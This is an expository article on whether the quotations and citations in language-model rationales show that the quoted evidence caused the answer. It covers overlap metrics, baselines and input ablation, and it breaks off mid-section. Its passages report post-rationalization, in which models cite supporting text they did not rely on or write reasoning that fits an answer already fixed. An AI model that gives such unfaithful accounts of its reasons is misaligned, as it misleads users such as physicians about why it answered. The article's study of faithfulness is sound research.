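# Does Quoting the Evidence Show That the Evidence Caused the Answer?

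## What it means for evidence to cause an answer

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it. People often give a model a question and a document, such as a nurse's note about a patient, a contract, or a few passages that a search engine has fetched (using fetched passages this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The model returns an answer and usually some reasons, which tend to quote the document or cite it by number. Here, "evidence" means the supplied text or any part of it, and "rationale" means the text that gives the reasons, whether it comes before or after the answer.

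Anyone can easily check whether quoted words appear in the document, and a program can count how many words the rationale shares with it, which researchers call lexical overlap. This count only measures how similar the two texts are. A high count does not establish that the model based its answer on the words it quoted, because that is a claim about cause and effect.

### Two models with the same rationale

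Suppose a hospital tries out two language models for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by how soon they need care. Both models read this invented note:

> Patient aged 78, chest pain since Tuesday, spreads to the left arm. No fever. Came by taxi.

Both answer "urgent", and both write the same rationale, word for word:

> The patient has "chest pain since Tuesday" that "spreads to the left arm". This kind of pain can come from the heart, so the case is urgent.

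Model A depends on the two quoted phrases. Deleting them from the note would make "urgent" much less likely. Model B depends on the patient's age, 78, which does not appear in the rationale. Deleting the two phrases would make "urgent" only slightly less likely, but changing the age to 38 would probably change the answer.

The output doesn't show which of the two models produced it. That doesn't matter for this patient, but it does for others. Model B sends a 38-year-old with the same pain in the same arm to the back of the queue, and a 78-year-old with a sore thumb to the front. A doctor who took Model B's rationale as an account of how it sorts patients would have expected the opposite in both cases.

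The pattern predates chatbots. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe it in two-part text classifiers, where a selector picks words from the input and a predictor sees only those words. In their made-up film review, the viewer liked a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", which happens to occur with negative reviews in its training data. It then passes on "disappointed", a more plausible reason for that verdict, and the predictor also returns a negative verdict. Although the design guarantees that the predictor sees only the highlighted word, that word does not determine the verdict.

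### Four items and the arrows between them

Each run of a model involves a question, some evidence, a rationale and an answer. We can draw an arrow from one item to another if changing the first, while holding the others fixed, would change the second. The question affects the other three, so it is simplest to keep it constant. The evidence may then affect the rationale, the answer or both, and the rationale may affect the answer or the answer may affect the rationale.

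The dispute is about the arrows that end at the answer. Let P(a | q, e) be the probability that the model gives answer a to question q with evidence e. The answer relies on the evidence if some suitable change from e to e′ makes P(a | q, e′) differ from P(a | q, e). The change has to be suitable because replacing the whole triage note with a shopping list would affect almost any answer, so we would learn nothing from it, while editing one phrase can show whether that phrase mattered. Economists can seldom rerun history with one detail changed, but anyone who can edit a language model's prompt can run this kind of test.

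Copied text is evidence for one causal arrow, the one from the note to the rationale. If both contain the words "spreads to the left arm", by far the most likely explanation is that the note shaped the rationale. The inference is stronger when the shared phrase is longer and more unusual. It is weaker for stock phrases and for sentences such as "The capital of Germany is Berlin", which a model can produce without a document. But the copied text doesn't show which arrows lead into the answer, since at least three causal structures can produce the same text.

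In the first case, the causes form a chain, where the evidence shapes the rationale and the rationale shapes the answer. The model writes out the chest pain and the left arm, and those written words push it towards "urgent". In the second, the evidence is a common cause of the rationale and the answer. The rationale repeats the evidence but doesn't affect the answer. In the third, the answer comes from somewhere else, such as the model's trained weights or a different part of the document, and the rationale quotes text that fits it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes the plainest example, in which the model already has the answer, writes it down, and attaches whichever passage agrees. This is usually called post-rationalization.

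| Structure | Arrows | If someone edits the quoted text and reruns the model | If someone alters the rationale before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | evidence → rationale → answer | the answer can change | the answer can change |
| Common cause | evidence → rationale; evidence → answer | the answer can change | the answer stays |
| Post-rationalization | other source → answer → rationale; evidence → rationale | the answer stays | the answer stays |

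Model A could have either of the first two structures. Model B has the third, at least for the quoted phrases, even though its answer does come from the note. "The model used the note" is therefore true of both models but too coarse to be very useful, so a claim of reliance has to specify which passage it is about.

Real models mix these structures, and the mix varies by task. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew diagrams of this sort for the instruction, the written reasoning and the answer, then intervened on one item at a time. They measured the average treatment effect, E(Y | do(X)) − E(Y), which is the change in average accuracy when the experimenter sets X. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, solved 78.2% of long additions. It still solved 76.4% when the researchers put wrong digits into its written working, but only 22.8% when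 they put a false hint in the instruction. On school word problems, by contrast, corrupted working reduced accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, and the false hint did no harm. The same model therefore depended on its written reasoning for one task and bypassed it for the other, and readers could not have learned this from the written reasoning alone.

A follow-up, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), tested models trained to reason at length. It classed DeepSeek-R1, trained with rewards for answers that a program could check, as a causal chain on five of six tasks. That label requires only a statistically significant effect, which can be small. On one of those five tasks, a set of logic questions, random reasoning cut accuracy from 80.7% to 74.0%, so most of the correct answers did not need the model's own reasoning. Neither study varied a separate document, so their figures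 bear on whether the rationale affects the answer but don't measure whether the evidence does.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) provide more direct data on that arrow, and on the third structure in particular. They took a value, such as a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that now gave the false value had relied on the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on parametric knowledge, meaning what its trained weights can produce without any document. Across six small and mid-sized open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims testable this way came from parametric knowledge. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from parametric knowledge still carried a citation, about the same rate as claims from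 the passages.

Those percentages depend on the edit. For one of the models, the share was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away, so the model relied on its memory more often when the false date was further off. The method also reveals little about what caused the original answer when a model adopts the false date. The model followed the edited passages when they contradicted its memory, but the original passages agreed with its memory, so either source might have been enough to produce the original answer.

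*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests how a citation can be correct even if the passage did not contribute to the answer. The study ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Van Dort and Heuss then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether this moved the model towards opening a citation bracket. Much of the effect came from matching names in the document and the question, such as "Uganda". The model's internal state at the answer word, where one would expect answering and citing to be linked, was not among the points that mattered most. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this to mean that citing can run in parallel with answering. The study covers one fairly small model and one-fact questions, and its main measure was only whether the model starts a citation, but it does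 show how a document's words could reach the rationale by a route that bypasses the answer.

### What the order of writing settles

A model writes from left to right, and each token (a word or a piece of one) can depend only on tokens to its left. So if the reply begins with "urgent" and the quotations follow, the quotations cannot have caused that "urgent". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this order predict-then-explain and the reverse explain-then-predict.

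The rule excludes only the chain. The triage note was in the prompt before the model wrote anything, so the chest pain could still have caused the answer directly, and the quotations could correctly report it afterwards. Some models also write a long stretch of reasoning before their visible reply. The phrase "spreads to the left arm" may appear in that reasoning, before the answer, and again in the explanation after it. The earlier copy might then have helped cause the answer, although the later one could not have.

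A quotation that comes before the answer can influence it, but doesn't necessarily do so. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict five small models' final yes-or-no answers from their internal state at the last token before any reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, most scores were above 0.9. The exception was logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the reasoning also improved accuracy most on this task, which suggests that the models worked out part of the answer as they wrote. When the researchers pushed the internal state towards the opposite answer, the reasoning often changed to match. For example, one model that had been right about a sentence on Lionel Messi then wrote that he is a basketball player.

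Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found much the same for a different choice, whether to call an outside tool. They could decode the choice from the model's internal state before the first word of reasoning, and steering that state reversed the choice in up to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. In one example, the user asks for a song and the only tool available sets the volume. The model normally explains that it cannot play music, but when steered it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100.

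By the last token before the reasoning, a model has already processed the whole prompt, including any document. An answer fixed at that point may therefore depend heavily on the document, so these results don't show that models ignore their evidence. Early commitment does count against the claim that the rationale causes the answer, and so against the idea that a quotation helped cause the answer because it came first.

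### Support, plausibility and faithfulness

Support, plausibility and faithfulness are three properties of a rationale that are easy to confuse. A quoted passage supports a claim if it backs the claim, whatever the model did with the passage. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They think explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

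Their practical advice follows from the definitions. Tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings, which measure plausibility. People who could tell by reading whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Their advice is also to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and nearly all explanations would fail a strict test.

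In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to citations. They call a citation of document d for statement s faithful if d is one of the retrieved documents, d supports s, and d had a causal impact on s. Most evaluations call a citation correct if it meets the first two conditions. The definition adds the third, which cannot be checked by reading d and s.

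In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model is asked for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that it is Berlin, another praises Berlin's nightlife, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first. If the model took the answer from that document, the citation is faithful. If the answer came from its weights and it then found a document that agreed, the citation is correct but post-rationalized. The output is identical in both cases. Wallat and colleagues went on to look for post-rationalized citations by planting matching words in documents that did not support the answer. In the triage example, both models quote phrases that appear in the note and support "urgent", so both meet the first two conditions, but only Model A meets the third.

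The definition does not specify how much causal impact is enough, and even a document that raises the probability of an answer from 0.97 to 0.98 has had some. It also doesn't provide a decisive test. Wallat and colleagues point out that a model with a faithful citation might keep its answer after someone alters the cited document, by relying on other evidence or on memory. An unchanged answer is therefore a reason to suspect that the citation is unfaithful, but not proof.

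The literature is hard to read because many authors use "faithfulness" to mean support. The clearest case is *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a widely used toolkit for scoring RAG systems. *Ragas* counts an answer as faithful to its context if the claims in it can be inferred from the context. A language model splits the answer into statements and checks each one, and the score is F = |V| / |S|, the number of supported statements divided by the total number of statements. An answer with four statements, three of them supported, scores 0.75. This is a sensible way to catch invented claims, but it doesn't measure what the model relied on. The statements about the pain in the triage rationale would score 1 whether they came from Model A or Model B. Es and colleagues validated the score against human annotators and found agreement in 95% of comparisons. That is good evidence that the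 score tracks support, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument it provides no evidence about what caused the answer.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes both senses of faithfulness. In the older sense, from text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it. In research on reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, requires the stated reasons to be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its opposite would affect the conclusion, and complete, so that no important cause is left out. Model B's rationale fails both requirements. The paper also requires the reasoning to be sound. If Model B had written "urgent, because the patient is 78", it would have described its reasoning accurately but could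 still be unfaithful by this definition, because age alone is a poor reason. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes the more practical criterion that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, such as the case of the 38-year-old with chest pain.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) separates corroborative attribution, which points to a source that backs the output, from contributive attribution, which points to a source that helped produce it. Van Dort and Heuss put the same distinction as two questions: "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" Below, "support" refers to the first question and "reliance" to the second. "Faithfulness" still means how accurately a rationale describes what produced the answer, except where an author uses it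 to mean support.

### What physicians do with a supporting citation

A study of physicians suggests that readers take a citation as more than an invitation to check a fact, which makes the distinction matter more. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each (736 decisions in all). The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval system the researchers had built, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then keep or change their own.

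Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help, though without a comparison group, some of that gain may come from simply thinking twice. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one citation, and 65.8% of the time when they saw none, so it is reasonable to give weight to a supporting passage.

The habit fails when the answer is wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician had started with the correct answer and CORA offered an incorrect one. Physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions. Those who saw support kept it in 8 of 23 and switched to CORA's incorrect answer in the other 15. The groups are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so someone already half persuaded may have judged a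 passage more favorably. Chanda and colleagues call the estimates imprecise and observational. Still, the difference between 92% and 35% is large, and it fits their explanation that a passage about the right disease can seem to prove an answer that it does not establish.

The study did not test whether CORA's answers relied on the passages it cited, and the physicians had no way to find out. They could judge whether a passage supported an answer, but a passage that a model cites after choosing its answer can support it just as well as one the model used. A doctor who checks Model B's two quotations will find that both are in the note and both suggest a heart problem. If doctors in a triage room behave at all like the physicians in this study, that check will make them more likely to accept an answer that the model based on the patient's age.

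## Measuring how much a rationale copies from its input

The doctor checks Model B's two quotations by looking them up in the triage note. Evaluators run the same kind of check with a program, often on thousands of outputs at a time. Whoever writes the program has to define what counts as a match and what to divide the number of matches by, while the doctor can leave both vague.

### The main measures

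One approach counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. N-gram precision is the share of the rationale's n-grams that also occur in the source:

precision = (n-grams of the rationale that occur in the source) / (all n-grams of the rationale)

*According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023) introduces a measure based on this formula, called QUIP-Score. It uses runs of 25 characters, about five words, and compares a model's output with a corpus that the model probably saw in training, such as Wikipedia, rather than with a document in the prompt. The formula also works for a single note. The triage rationale has 27 words, so it has 25 runs of three words. Five of these occur in the note ("chest pain since", "pain since Tuesday", "spreads to the", "to the left" and "the left arm"), so its three-word precision is 5/25, or 0.20. With runs of 25 characters, the score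 would be zero even though both quotations are exact, because the longer one has only 24 characters.

Coverage divides by the length of the source instead:

coverage = (words of the source inside a matched quotation) / (all words of the source)

The two quotations take up nine of the note's 17 words, a coverage of 53%. Coverage and three-word precision can differ sharply. A rationale consisting only of "came by taxi" would have a three-word precision of 1 and a coverage of 18%.

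Exact matching rejects a quotation over a stray space or a changed comma, so some evaluators use fuzzy matching. Li, Burre and colleagues (2026), in *EVIGEN*, describe a system that predicts a patient's outcome from medical records and writes a rationale with quotations. To check each quotation, they slide the shorter text along the longer one and keep the best fit:

partial ratio = 100 × max over w of LCS(s, w) / |s|

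Here s is the shorter text (normally the quotation), and w is a stretch of the longer text as long as s. LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence, meaning the most characters they share in the same order. Li and colleagues first standardize capitalization, spacing and special characters, then accept any quotation that scores 90 or more. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, they score the pieces separately and keep the lowest score.

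Both triage quotations score 100. But the tolerance for typing errors also lets some serious errors through. "Patient aged 38, chest pain since Tuesday" has 41 characters, of which 40 match the note, so it scores 97.6 and passes. The one wrong character is in the patient's age, which Model B's answer depends on.

A shared "Tuesday" is better evidence of copying than a shared "the", and the last kind of measure takes this into account. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, weight each word by its inverse document frequency (idf), which is higher for words that occur in fewer texts. They call the result lexical anchoring. It compares a piece of reasoning R with an answer A, leaving out function words and any answer words that already appear in the question:

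lexical anchoring = Σ idf(w) · min(tf_R(w), tf_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) · tf_A(w)

Here, tf_R(w) and tf_A(w) are the number of times word w occurs in R and A, respectively. Replacing the answer with the evidence would produce a version of coverage that gives more credit for rare words.

| Measure | Calculation for the triage rationale | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word precision | 5 of 25 runs | 0.20 | 0.20 |
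| Coverage of the note | 9 of 17 words | 53% | 53% |
| Partial ratio of each quotation | all characters match | 100 | 100 |

The columns must be identical because each measure is computed only from the note and the rationale, and these were the same for both models. A more sophisticated matching rule would also give both models the same score. The models differ in what they would have answered if the note had been different, and neither the note nor the rationale contains that information.

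### From words copied to words considered

In *When PCOS Meets Eating Disorders*, for example, Prasad and McRoy (2026) base a claim about reliance on an overlap score. They collected 1,000 Reddit posts that mention polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a common hormonal condition. Two annotators marked each post for three problems: distress about body image, disordered eating, and metabolic or weight difficulties. For each problem, they wrote yes or no, a justification, and supporting quotations from the post. Prasad and McRoy trained three small open models on 700 of the posts and tested them on 150 others. The best model, Gemma-2-2B, got all three labels right on 75.3% of the test posts.

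A program assessed the explanations by extracting every phrase a model had put in quotation marks and searching for it in the post. Each of the three models had at least one matched span in all 150 posts. The models averaged 13 to 15 quoted phrases and 11 to 12 matched spans per post, and coverage ranged from 23.6% to 27.8%. Prasad and McRoy write that coverage shows "the breadth of textual evidence models considered when making classifications".

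Coverage measures how much of the post a model copied, which doesn't show how much of it the model considered. A language model processes the whole post before it writes anything, and its label might depend on a single word or on the general tone. Span length is also a simpler explanation for the differences in coverage between models. Gemma-2-2B had the highest coverage and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B the lowest, yet they matched almost the same number of spans per post (11.6 and 11.4). Gemma's spans were longer, at 7.8 words compared with 6.3.

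The training weakens the inference further. Prasad and McRoy trained the models to reproduce the annotators' full text, including the quotations, so a model that left them out would have done worse. This training should make the models quote often from the test posts, whether or not their labels depend on the quoted words. From the same 700 examples, a model could learn which posts annotators mark "yes" and, as a partly separate skill, which phrases they tend to copy.

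The order of the output probably isn't evidence that the quotations caused the labels either. Prasad and McRoy list the yes-or-no decisions first, then the clinical reasoning, then the quoted phrases, and the annotators' instructions have the same order. If the models wrote in that order, the quotations came too late to have caused the labels, although the post could have caused both. The models probably did write in that order, but the paper prints no complete output to confirm it. If they instead finished one problem before starting the next, quotations about body image could have come before the label for disordered eating.

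Some of the matches are also very weak. In Prasad and McRoy's detailed example, Qwen3-1.7B quotes the phrase "need advice on how to drop this weight". The post's wording is slightly different, and the program records two matches for the phrase, one of which is just the words "on how". The quotation "Gaining weight despite efforts", from DeepSeek's model, counts as a match because the post contains "gaining weight". With 13 or more quoted phrases per post and a rule this loose, every post is almost certain to have at least one match.

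Prasad and McRoy also report a correlation above 0.62 between the number of phrases a model quotes and the number of matched spans, and conclude that the citations were accurately traceable. A correlation can't show that, because it would be 1 even if the model invented exactly half of its quotations in every post.

Prasad and McRoy's accuracy figures show that a matched span doesn't guarantee correct labels. Gemma-2-2B got at least one label wrong in 37 of the 150 posts, and all 37 had a matched span. In 13 of them, the annotators had found none of the three problems. Most of the quoted wording did come from the posts, which may be useful in a tool meant to help a human screener find the relevant passage. But Prasad and McRoy report no test in which they removed the quoted words and asked for the labels again, so their results don't show whether the labels depended on those words.

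### What to compare an overlap score with

A coverage of 28% is hard to interpret without knowing what a rationale would score if it had nothing to do with the post. One way to find out is to pair each rationale with the wrong input. Take a second invented triage note:

> Patient aged 31, twisted the left ankle, pain since Tuesday. Came by bike.

The chest-pain rationale shares one three-word sequence with this note, "pain since Tuesday", and scores 0.04. This is the chance level for this pair, well below the 0.20 that the rationale scores against the correct note.

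The chance level can be far from zero. Weller and colleagues scored 1,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of training text, against Wikipedia and found an average of 17.0%. Wikipedia pages scored 99.9%. Posts about one medical condition share much more vocabulary than random documents do, so short matches such as "weight gain" or "diagnosed with PCOS" would probably appear in many of the wrong posts too. Prasad and McRoy don't report how rationales score against the wrong posts.

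A rationale that beats the wrong-input baseline has very likely taken words from its own input. Comparing against this baseline doesn't distinguish Model A from Model B, because both beat it by the same amount.

A second comparison keeps the note and reverses the answer. Suppose someone asks a model to defend the answer "not urgent", and it writes:

> There is "No fever. Came by taxi", and the "chest pain since Tuesday" has lasted for days, so the case can wait.

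This rationale is medically unsound, but its coverage is 53%, the same as that of the rationale for "urgent", and its three-word precision is slightly higher, at 0.25. If rationales for both answers copy equally much from the input, the amount of copying provides no evidence about why the model chose one answer over the other. The comparison takes only one more prompt.

The third baseline is a plain copy of the input. A rationale that copied the entire triage note would have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 100%, but it would contain no reasons. In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) worked out what this baseline means for a related score. He had built a system that looks up entries in a knowledge base and puts them into a model's prompt. He tested ten models on 510 questions whose correct answers were names from that knowledge base, and scored recall, the share of the correct names that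 appeared in the answer.

Without the entries, the models' average recall was 0.265. With them it was about 0.92, which looks like a triumph for the system. O'Hare then asked what a program would score if it returned the supplied text unchanged. For each question this is a simple fraction:

copy ceiling = (correct names that occur in the supplied text) / (all correct names)

The ceiling averaged 0.964, and every model scored between 0.022 and 0.067 below it. A model can score above the ceiling, for instance by remembering a name that the supplied text leaves out. Answers contained a correct name missing from the text in only three of 11,360 checks (1,136 correct names for each of ten models).

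O'Hare cautions that the score can't show whether the models reasoned. In his example, someone asks which component Project A needs. The supplied text states that the project uses Module B and that Module B depends on Component C. A model that connects these two facts will answer "Component C", but so will a program that pastes in the whole text, and both will get full marks.

O'Hare scored names in answers, but the same baseline applies to quotations in rationales. The rise from 0.265 to 0.92 in his study is causal evidence that the answers depended on the supplied text, because it compares the same model on the same questions with and without that text.

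The same comparison also showed a less welcome effect. Of the correct names missing from the supplied text, the models produced 12.1% without the text and only 0.4% with it. O'Hare doesn't settle why, but the models may have limited their answers to what the text contained. An overlap score computed only from the answers given with the text would have revealed neither effect.

He also tried a version of the wrong-input baseline in which the model was given the wrong text before it answered. A model judge rated answers to 57 questions from 0 to 5. The correct text raised the average rating by 0.81 over no text, and text looked up for a different question raised it by 0.63. In the direct comparison, the correct text was ahead by 0.15, with an interval from −0.13 to +0.45. Having some text clearly helped, but the test did not clearly show that the correct text helped more than the wrong text.

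Part of the reason may be that the wrong texts contained, on average, 29% of the names that mattered for the question, compared with 86% for the correct text. Names recur across a specialized knowledge base, so anyone who builds a wrong-input baseline should measure how much of the right material it contains by accident.

### Less copying, more dependence

Model B shows that overlap can be high when reliance on the quoted words is low. Peng and colleagues found the opposite, which is why they call their own measure of lexical anchoring "an insufficient proxy".

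Peng and colleagues study a method for producing training data in which a model sees a question and its answer, then writes reasoning that leads from one to the other. This reasoning is post-hoc because the model sees the answer before writing it. Other models then learn from the reasoning, but they won't have the answer when they reason for themselves. Peng and colleagues therefore want the reasoning to depend on the answer as little as possible. An obvious check is to count how many of the answer's distinctive words it contains.

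For a deeper check, they measure how much easier the reasoning is to predict when the answer is visible. At each token they compute the entropy H, a standard measure of uncertainty about what comes next, once with the answer in view and once without it:

trajectory anchoring = average over tokens of [H(next token | question, reasoning so far) − H(next token | question, answer, reasoning so far)]

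A large value means that giving the model the answer strongly affects the text it predicts. One measure can be high while the other is low. For example, one control text in the study keeps the answer's function words and punctuation but replaces most of its content words with placeholders. This text shares few distinctive words with the answer, but anyone who has the answer can predict almost every token of the text.

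Peng and colleagues then told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. On a rescaled version of each measure, lexical anchoring fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, while trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5. A more forceful instruction gave almost the same result (40.5 and 52.7). They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it, much as people told not to think of a white bear find it hard to think of anything else. The measurements don't depend on this explanation, which is speculative.

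The drop in overlap is small, and overlap is still somewhat informative here, because lexical and trajectory anchoring fell together, to 30.3 and 33.3, when the model wrote an abstract plan before the reasoning. The effects on the models trained on the data were also mixed. With the forceful instruction, Qwen3-8B scored lower on a test of long conversations (33.0 instead of 38.2) but higher on a test of single questions (52.8 instead of 50.8). The study compares reasoning with an answer rather than with a document, so it concerns a different causal link from the one between a triage note and a label. Still, it illustrates how an instruction or a training method that targets the words can change them while leaving the dependence unchanged or making it stronger.

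Instructions to copy more can also raise overlap without making answers more accurate. Weller and colleagues added phrases such as "According to Wikipedia" to questions, which generally raised the overlap with Wikipedia. On a set of search-engine questions, a prompt that introduced a direct quotation from Wikipedia raised ChatGPT's QUIP-Score from 32.8 to 33.8 but lowered the share of correct answers from 32.9% to 27.6%. Other prompts raised both. For questions with short answers, Weller and colleagues asked for the answer first and scored only the explanation that followed, so the explanation could not have caused the answer in that reply.

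### What overlap is good for

Overlap is still a useful measure. It is easy to compute and repeat, and it works very well for checking whether a quotation is real. Models often fail this check. Li and colleagues asked several models to predict from hospital records whether patients would die within a year, and to support each prediction with five quotations. When the models had the full record, all five quotations passed the check in only 9.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's rationales and 24.9% of GPT-4o-mini's. When the researchers' own system selected the passages first, the figures rose to 72.6% and 72.9%. A doctor would want to know about the failures, and string matching finds them without a second model or an expert.

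Li and colleagues describe these rationales as more faithful, meaning that the record supports them. In their system, a separate predictor computes the risk from passages in the record. The language model then receives the finished probability and the top-ranked passages, each with a score for its contribution, and writes the rationale. For the mortality task, its instructions require the reasoning about each passage to agree with the direction of that score. The quotations in the rationale can't have caused the prediction, because the prediction came first. The passages they come from may well have contributed to it, but the evidence for that comes from the predictor and the scores, not from string matching.

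A real quotation can also fail to fully support the claim it is attached to. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 medical questions along with sections of clinical guidelines, and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Most models attached at least one real quotation to more than 90% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%.

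In most of the failures, the quote supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" and quoted a sentence that recommends the aspirin but doesn't mention week 12. A language model judged whether the quotes supported the claims, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases.

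When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections for the missing support, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. They conclude that many claims are grounded in what the models had read. The search shows that the sections contained the support, but the models could also have known common medical advice from training, and the study doesn't test which source the claims came from.

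Higher overlap is also some evidence that an answer is true. Weller and colleagues sorted answers into four groups by QUIP-Score and checked 50 from each by hand. They found invented information in 20% and 22% of the answers in the two groups that scored below 0.5, and in 6% of those in the group above 0.75.

Finally, overlap can show that words came from the input if the model could not easily have guessed them. In O'Hare's run without any supplied text, models still produced about a quarter of the correct names, so a name that appears in both the text and the answer did not necessarily come from the text. A researcher can test rationales the same way, by asking for one without the document and checking which of the "copied" phrases still appear.

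### Training a model to copy

The best argument for a link between copying and reliance comes from Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*. They measure copying with two formulas, where the fragments f are the stretches of the response that also occur in the context and |A| is the length of the response:

copy coverage = Σ |f| / |A|

copy density = Σ |f|² / |A|

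Copy coverage and copy density both divide by the length of the response, unlike the coverage above. Copy density squares the length of each fragment, so longer fragments count for more. If we count only the two quotations in the triage rationale as fragments, its copy coverage is 9/27, or 0.33, and its copy density is (4² + 5²)/27, or 1.52. Nine scattered single words would have the same copy coverage but a copy density of 0.33.

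Long and colleagues first compared six models' answers to 839 questions and found that the models that copied more from the context also made fewer claims that the context didn't support. Because the models can differ in many ways besides how much they copy, the researchers then tested the effect of copying by training models to prefer responses that copy heavily. They trained on only 365 questions with contexts and tested the models on FaithEval, a set of questions whose contexts contradict common knowledge. A model scores a point on FaithEval by answering according to the context.

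Llama-3-8B reached 92.8% after this training, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method, which used 18,000 training samples. On two other base models, the training beat the best competing method by 12.2 and 24.5 points. When the contexts were true, average accuracy across several sets of questions also rose, from 90.3% to 95.7%.

The FaithEval result is evidence that the models rely on the context, because an answer that follows the context against common knowledge is unlikely to come from memory. But besides encouraging copying, the training gave the models direct practice in choosing the answer that fits the context. Long and colleagues attached the correct answer to the best high-copying response and wrong answers to the other high-copying responses, and trained the model to prefer the one with the correct answer. The training needed this step because a text full of copied fragments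 could go with either a right or a wrong answer.

Long and colleagues also looked inside the models and concluded that the training had weakened the models' confidence in their own memory. Their method counts a token as knowledge from the context if it appears there, and as knowledge from memory if the model favors it when run without the context. The memory criterion compares two runs, which improves on counting words. But the context criterion is lexical overlap again, so the analysis can't serve as an independent check on whether overlap reflects reliance on the context.

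This result gives someone reading a single answer from such a model some confidence that the model would have followed the document over its memory if the two had disagreed. But the result is an average, and about 7% of Llama-3-8B's answers on FaithEval still didn't match the context. The copied words may not help identify those answers. A model trained to copy will tend to copy whether or not its answer depends on the text, so a quotation from it is weaker evidence of reliance than one from a model that quotes only occasionally.

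The average also concerns the document as a whole. FaithEval tests whether an answer follows the context when the context conflicts with what the model remembers, and a model could pass by relying on any part of the context. Model B could pass such a test by relying on the patient's age and still quote the chest pain and the left arm.

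## Removing the quoted evidence: how the test works and how to read it

An evaluator can test whether "urgent" depended specifically on the chest pain and the left arm by removing those phrases from the note and asking the model again. This is called input ablation, which means removing, masking or replacing part of the input and measuring how the answer changes. Each edit requires only one more run, but the results need careful interpretation because almost any edit changes a model's output a little.

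### Running the test

The evaluator first runs the model on the full note and records the answer and its probability. Many models provide this probability directly. For the others, the evaluator can estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model answers "urgent". The evaluator then deletes the quoted phrases and runs the model on the edited note in a fresh conversation. If the earlier rationale were still in the conversation, the model could read "chest pain since Tuesday" there even though the phrase had been deleted from the note.

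Suppose the two triage models give these results:

| Text removed from the note | Model A: probability of "urgent" | Model B: probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| "chest pain since Tuesday" | 0.90 | not run |
| "spreads to the left arm" | 0.89 | not run |
| Both phrases | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| The age | 0.91 | 0.30 |

Deleting both phrases lowers the probability by 0.57 for Model A and by 0.01 for Model B. Deleting the age lowers it by 0.01 for Model A and by 0.62 for Model B. The models wrote the same rationale, and this is the first measurement on which they differ.

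Some of the smaller differences may be noise. If the evaluator estimated each probability from 100 runs, an estimate near 0.92 would have a standard error of about 0.03, so chance could easily explain Model A's drop to 0.89 but not the drop to 0.35. The simplest way to measure the noise is to repeat the unedited run. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) did this with AI agents that check biomedical claims. Across 382 groups of runs, the agent's citations differed in five groups after a change upstream of the agent, and its verdicts differed in two. When the runs were repeated without the change, citations differed in eight groups and verdicts in two, so the change had no detectable effect.

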